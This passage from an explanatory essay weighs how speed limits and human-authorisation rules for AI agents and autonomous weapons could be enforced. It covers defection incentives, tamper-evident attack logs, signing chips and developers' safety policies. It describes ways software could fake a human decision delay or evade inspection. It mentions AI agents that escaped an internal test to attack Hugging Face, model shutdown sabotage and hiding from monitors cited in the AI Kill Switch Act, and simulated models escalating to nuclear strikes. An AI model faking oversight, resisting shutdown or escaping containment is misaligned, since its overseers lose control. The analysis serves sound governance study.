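Gwern's economic case rests on staffing as well as speed. People cost money and are hard to recruit in large numbers. He points to the US Air Force, which struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and to signs that their workload was leading them to rubber-stamp decisions. A delay doesn't create more pilots or lower their wages. It may reduce the pressure to approve quickly, but a pilot supervising 40 drones would still have little time for each.

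Gwern also argues that people eventually add more mistakes than they correct. His example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that engines suggested. From about 2007, he writes, victories increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

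More time should help with errors of this kind, and the correspondence results fit that explanation. Extra time helps less when people lose the ability to judge the advice. Gwern compares such people to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. A driver who no longer knows the area can study a bad route for an hour without seeing what is wrong with it.

Gwern argues that acting can make a system more intelligent by helping it learn. An agent can choose which data to collect, test its own ideas and find out where it was wrong, while a tool learns only from the data people give it. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned by predicting moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. YouTube's recommendation system also improved when it began learning from the effects of its own recommendations instead of just predicting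 the next video. The work's lead author said this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

A speed limit on actions barely reduces this advantage. AlphaGo's games against itself affected nobody, so a rule about trades or payments would not have slowed them. A delay would slow learning only where the system has to try things in the real world. If each trial depends on the last and has to wait 15 minutes, an agent can run at most 96 a day.

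But the argument about intelligence counts less against an advice-only firm than against the tool AIs Gwern criticises, which never learned by acting. The firm can take advice from a system that did learn that way and still leave the decision to its staff. For example, a Go player who copied AlphaGo's moves by hand would benefit from everything it had learned. The firm falls behind mainly when its software needs to learn from the firm's own actions, because a person has to carry out each trial.

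Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. If a long delay applied to everyone, most of that pressure would come from wages. At £30 an hour, a one-minute decision costs 50p. That is trivial for a £40,000 payment but ten times the price of a 5p online advert, so no delay would make it worthwhile for people to approve such adverts individually.

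## Who could enforce a speed limit against defectors?

A long delay keeps an advice-only firm competitive only if its rivals obey the delay. Game theorists call an actor that breaks a rule others keep a defector. A firm that secretly ignored a 15-minute delay could respond in a millisecond while everyone else waited, so a longer delay increases the reward for defecting.

A defector is easiest to stop when its actions have to pass through a particular point, as they do in financial markets but not on battlefields.

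| Setting | Who controls the point that actions pass through | Can others see a breach? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | The exchange, whose computer receives every order | The question hardly arises, because orders can't avoid the delay | The exchange can reject the order or exclude the trader |
| National market | The regulator, through the exchanges and brokers it licenses | Usually, from trading records | Fines or loss of a licence |
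| Cyber operations | Each owner, for its own network only | Often the damage, less often the culprit | Blocking, and prosecution or sanctions if someone identifies the culprit |
| Rival militaries | Each military, for its own forces only | The attack, but not whether a person decided on it | Retaliation, sanctions or the end of the treaty |

A trader on IEX can't bypass the coil of fiber that delays orders, but an exchange can abolish its own delay if selling speed is more profitable. A national regulator can bind all the exchanges it licenses, but its powers mostly end at the border. In cyberspace, investigators may never identify the culprit, because intruders often work through hijacked computers.

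### When does defection pay?

Defection pays if

g > p × L

where g is what the defector gains, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, and L is what the defector then loses.

Suppose steel buyers must wait 15 minutes before accepting an offer, and a firm can gain £200,000 by breaking the rule and getting a cheap batch first. The fine is £2 million. If the regulator detects one breach in five, the expected loss is £400,000, so the firm is better off waiting. If it detects one in twenty, the expected loss is only £100,000, so the firm is better off breaking the rule. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the fine above £4 million or detect more than one breach in ten.

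Good records can make up for poor detection. A firm that breaks the rule 20 times gains £4 million. With a 5 per cent chance of noticing each breach, the regulator has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of noticing at least one. If it can fine the firm only for the breaches it noticed, the expected fines total £2 million, half the gain. If one discovery lets it search the firm's records and find the other 19, the expected fines total nearly £26 million. A firm that broke the rule only once would still gain more than its expected fine.

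A regulator can also reduce the gain from defecting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that an attacker may hold back either because the attack is unlikely to achieve its aims or because the consequences would be unacceptable. A bank that holds a suspicious payment relies on the first reason, since the thief gets nothing even if nobody catches him.

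### When nobody is left to punish

The incentive test assumes that someone can still impose the loss. A trading firm with assets of £5 million can't pay a £50 million fine, so its L is about £5 million. In war, the victim often has to punish the attacker itself, and the attacker's first move may leave it unable to.

Let s be the chance that the victim or its allies can still punish a defector. Defection is then worthwhile if g > p × s × L. Suppose a country would gain 50 units (g) from an automated attack that a treaty forbids. Its rival would identify the breach nine times in ten (p) and inflict a loss of 200 (L). If the rival can always respond, the expected loss is 180 and the country keeps the treaty. But if the attack has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the rival's ability to respond, the expected loss drops to 0.9 × 0.2 × 200 = 36, and attacking is worthwhile. Threatening a loss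 of 400 would raise the expected loss to 72 and restore deterrence. If the attack is certain to disable everyone who might retaliate, s is zero and no threat can deter it.

Nuclear submarines hidden at sea keep s high, but fast conventional or cyber attacks may come with no such guarantee.

Fear of being attacked can also lead honest countries to defect. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, warns that a country which secretly kept forbidden weapons could fatally attack an honest treaty partner. Partners who feared this would have a reason to keep some weapons too. Suppose a country sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is preparing an automated attack, which would do it 300 units of damage unless it had automated defences. Even if it had no wish to attack anyone, it could avoid 90 units of expected damage by breaking the treaty to build those defences.

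Fujimoto and Benz describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues under which rivals would punish any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI by sabotaging it before it succeeded. The rivals would still be strong enough to act at that point, but they would have to recognise the bid in time, and their sabotage could itself start a war. The proposal also works better against large development projects than for enforcing limits on action, because spies would find much less evidence of a country switching its existing drones to automatic fire.

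### Why a slow response proves little

Arms inspectors usually rely on physical differences. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

A drone that waits for a person's command and one that fires by itself may have identical hardware and differ only in their software. Gubrud (2014) reports a common objection in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that countries will never let foreigners inspect their weapons' software. Even clearly written software can be hard to interpret, and a country might deliberately obscure its code. Altmann adds that the owner could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

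Behaviour in combat can give clues to a breach. If a drone returns fire a tenth of a second after an attack, software almost certainly made the decision, because a person needs about a third of a second to react. Altmann lists suspiciously fast reactions among the possible signs of a breach, along with a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. If a force with 20 operators carries out 600 attacks in ten minutes, each operator has an average of 20 seconds per attack.

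A slow response is easy to fake. Software can choose a target in a millisecond, wait a minute and then fire. An outside observer can't tell whether an officer spent that minute studying the target, clicked "approve" without looking, or was absent.

Software can wait a minute before acting so that its decision looks like a person's. This still complies with a rule that sets a minimum response time, and a slower opponent gets the full benefit of the delay. But it defeats the purpose of a rule meant to ensure that a person decides whether to kill someone. A minimum delay is therefore easier to enforce than a requirement for human authorisation, as long as observers can tell when the delay began.

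### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accepted that nobody can prove in advance that a weapon will never fire by itself. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. The scheme is for remotely controlled weapons and works in five steps:

1. The control console records the images and data the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes for the operator and the responsible commander, which could come from physical keys needed to operate the weapon.
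2. The system computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, but from which nobody can reconstruct the record itself.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command. It also sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
4. The country keeps the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes.
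5. If other countries suspect a breach, the organisation asks for the record, computes the hash again and compares the two.

If the console logs a command at 10:00:05 and the drone fires at 10:00:07, a human could have ordered the shot. If the drone had fired at 10:00:04, the command could not have caused it. If the country later edits the video to add an operator, the video will no longer match the hash.

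Altmann's 2024 version adds random checks. The organisation would ask for records only once they were no longer useful to an enemy, perhaps months after the attack but probably not much more than a year. He expects the cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. A weapon that destroys itself on impact would have to send its data back before it hits.

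The hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the system sealed it, but not that the record was accurate. Software might have sent the command while the operator's hands rested on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and an officer could lend someone his key. Weapons that a country never declared would have no glass box.

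The checks may also come too late to deter cheating, because a country that can win a war in a week may not care what inspectors conclude a year later. Altmann himself says the scheme still needs development and testing, and that researchers should systematically study how countries might cheat.

Under Gubrud and Altmann's standard for human control, a commander must both give the order and have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. A military that took AI advice but left every decision to people could therefore still break the rule if its officers relied on software to identify targets.

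They would let some defensive systems fire automatically to protect people when human reactions are too slow. Even then, the system should wait for a human decision for as long as safety permits. If a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds and the ship must launch its interceptor within 25, the crew would have those 25 seconds to decide before the system could fire by itself.

### Better logs and special chips

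A valid digital signature doesn't show that a person was present when the computer signed. *A-Tag* (2026) describes a device that uses a secure chip to sign a hash of the document only after checking for a live human. This could stop AI agents and other software from approving things when nobody is present. However, the device doesn't identify the person, and a live human can still approve a document without reading it.

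Identifying the person behind a signature requires a list that matches signing keys to people. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, acknowledges that whoever controls this list decides which person each key represents. A military in charge of its own list could register 20 keys under 20 officers' names and give them all to one program. An outside body would have to control the list, or at least check it.

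An outsider also needs to know that no records are missing. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that a set of records can be incomplete even if every record is genuine. A hundred properly signed attack orders don't rule out a 101st attack that nobody ordered. The paper's method links each record to the earlier ones, and the paper recommends that customers check the log with an independent tool, on computers outside the vendor's control. The operator still controls the equipment that signs the records, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness.

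Special hardware might reduce the need to trust the operator. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that countries could use it to prove to each other that their drones are set to require a human in the loop, which might help prevent accidental escalation. If a drone could fire only when a particular chip authorized it, the owner could not cheat just by loading new software after an inspection, but would have to tamper with the chip or replace it. Even a perfect chip could not show how carefully the person had considered the decision.

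*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning a commander's intentions and the rules of engagement into clauses that software can apply. A drone would carry some of the clauses, check each action against them, and send back a record of its decisions once it regained contact. The commander's judgement would operate "at the speed of the system". The record might prove that the drone had followed its orders exactly, but the drone would not have waited for a person before acting. Because the record can't settle the question, a treaty would also have to specify whether a decision made the day before counts as human control.

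### Limits that need no enforcer

Some limits may not need policing because each side benefits from keeping them. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, makes this argument in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He thinks a pause in AI development would collapse as soon as one country suspected another of cheating. But he calls two other measures "self-enforcing": human authorisation of all lethal force, and direct crisis lines between governments. In his view, a military whose systems can escalate without authorisation endangers itself first.

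Experiments give this worry some support. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases most of them took violent or even nuclear action. A later study of 12 models had similar results. These were simulations, and developers have since released much more capable models, so the results are evidence of a possible danger but weaker evidence of its size.

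A limit is self-enforcing only if a country does better by keeping it, whatever its rival does. Suppose an automated force's mistakes do its owner 10 units of harm, and an authorisation gate prevents them. If only one side automates, it gains a speed advantage and the other side loses as much as it gains. The table shows a country's result when that advantage is worth 4 units and when it is worth 30.

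| Value of speed and the country's choice | Rival keeps its gate | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units, keeps its gate | 0 | −4 |
| 4 units, automates | −6 | −10 |
| 30 units, keeps its gate | 0 | −30 |
| 30 units, automates | 20 | −10 |

When speed is worth only 4 units, the country does better keeping the gate whether or not its rival automates, as Amir argues. When speed is worth 30 units, it does better automating either way. Its rival faces the same choice, so both automate and end up with −10, when both could have had 0 by keeping the gate. In this simple model, the gate is self-enforcing only if the harm from mistakes is greater than the value of speed.

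Amir's argument is therefore strong for nuclear weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic and a country that can retaliate later gains little from launching within seconds. It is much weaker for a close-range drone fight. Altmann notes that the delay from human reaction times hardly matters against a far weaker enemy, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target or one's own weapons. A crisis line is easier to defend because it doesn't slow anyone down, though each government still has to decide whether to tell the truth on it.

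Some business gates pass the same test. Suppose a firm's software makes a £1 million mistake in one of every 1,000 large transfers, and an employee who checks every large transfer would catch half of these mistakes. Each check saves £500 on average. If a check costs £20 in wages and delay, the firm should keep checking even if all its rivals stop.

### A cap that moves as people learn

Where a limit does need an enforcer, someone has to decide how strict it should be, and the right answer may change as people learn more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which a "speed limit" is a cap on how quickly a company can scale up a new technology, for example by developing it further or giving it to more users.

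In the model, a company is scaling up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. The company learns about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Learning by scaling up is risky because, in the model, it can't be undone, while waiting delays any benefits. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear the full harm.

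Suppose a step up in scale is worth +10 to society if the technology is good and −10 if it is bad, while the company gets +20 or −5. On average, society benefits only if the chance that the technology is good exceeds 50 per cent, but the company benefits if it exceeds 20 per cent. Between those figures, the company wants to go ahead and society would rather wait.

In the model, the best policy is a cap set at the level the regulator would itself choose given what it knows. The company pays nothing below the cap, and the penalty for exceeding it is infinite. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more. For example, it might allow an AI firm 1,000 users in the first month and 10,000 in the second if no serious problems appear.

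The regulator doesn't need to know everything the company knows. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If a company this keen on risk stops at 400 users, it has probably learned something worrying, and slowing down is good for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the cap gives the best worst-case result across everything the company might privately know and however keen it is on risk.

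The adaptive cap is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later. If the regulator had promised to reward the company for reaching the cap, for example, it would later want to cancel the reward, because the reward might push the company past the point where it should stop.

These results depend on a regulator that wants what is best for society, can see how far the company has gone, and can impose an unlimited penalty. If L is infinite in the incentive test, any chance of detection is enough to deter a breach. There is also only one company in the model, so no competitor can gain by exceeding the cap while others obey, and nobody can move to another country. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor and enforce it.

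A regulator could use the same approach to limit agents' actions. It might let purchasing agents make ten purchases an hour, then raise the limit if few of them go wrong. This would let the regulator learn from experience, but the proof wouldn't apply to a market with many competing firms.

### What AI developers do about their rivals

AI developers have planned for defection in their own safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

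Anthropic's earlier policy appeared firmer. It committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company would no longer pause if it believed it was not ahead of its competitors.

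The old promise was less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, says that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, lists an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

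If every company promised to pause only while it was ahead, those that thought they were behind would never pause, and the leader would pause at most until the others caught up.

A company's threat to relax its safeguards could in principle discourage rivals from relaxing theirs, but carrying it out is a poor punishment. Unlike a fine, it puts the public at risk and may not hurt the defector at all. The company also decides for itself whether its rivals have broken the rules, and it benefits commercially if it concludes that they have.

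In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators. In the incentive test, they would raise the chance of detecting a company that rushed its safeguards, but customers, investors or a government would have to impose the loss on a company that was caught. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

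These rules and appeals mostly concern how fast companies develop and release models, so they are only indirect evidence about limits on how fast systems act. They suggest that even companies worried about safety will not accept a competitive disadvantage indefinitely, and a firm that keeps people in charge of its payments may feel the same pressure. But a bank can hold a payment without knowing anything about the rival firm that sent it, whereas holding back a new model requires someone to know what is happening inside a laboratory.

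### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the US government power over some of these companies. It would cover companies that offer others a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from that system the year before. They would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop the model from running, or shut it down.

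The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding what it is doing from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company would carry out the order itself, so the government would not control the switch. The government would then verify compliance, for example by audit or inspection.

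Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. If a company's system brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue would exceed even the highest fine, though its daily profit might not. The government could also ask a court to intervene. Still, these fines are far smaller than the infinite penalty in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Lawyers might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped from it, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place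 in a controlled environment, but they would still have to explain how the bill could cover an unreleased model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents supports his point about speed, while his concern about competition is a prediction. On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to get it passed before the session ended.

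The bill's graduated measures include throttling, or reducing how fast a model runs. This would put a speed limit on action for every customer of the model at once. If throttling added 60 seconds to each answer, the autonomous firm in the earlier comparison would be only twice as fast as its rival, the same result as with the 60-second delay.

AI companies that run models for thousands of customers control a point through which many firms' actions pass, much as an exchange does. But the bill would permit such an order only after an incident, and acting faster than people can respond would not count as one. Throttling would also have no effect on a firm or military that runs a model on its own computers.
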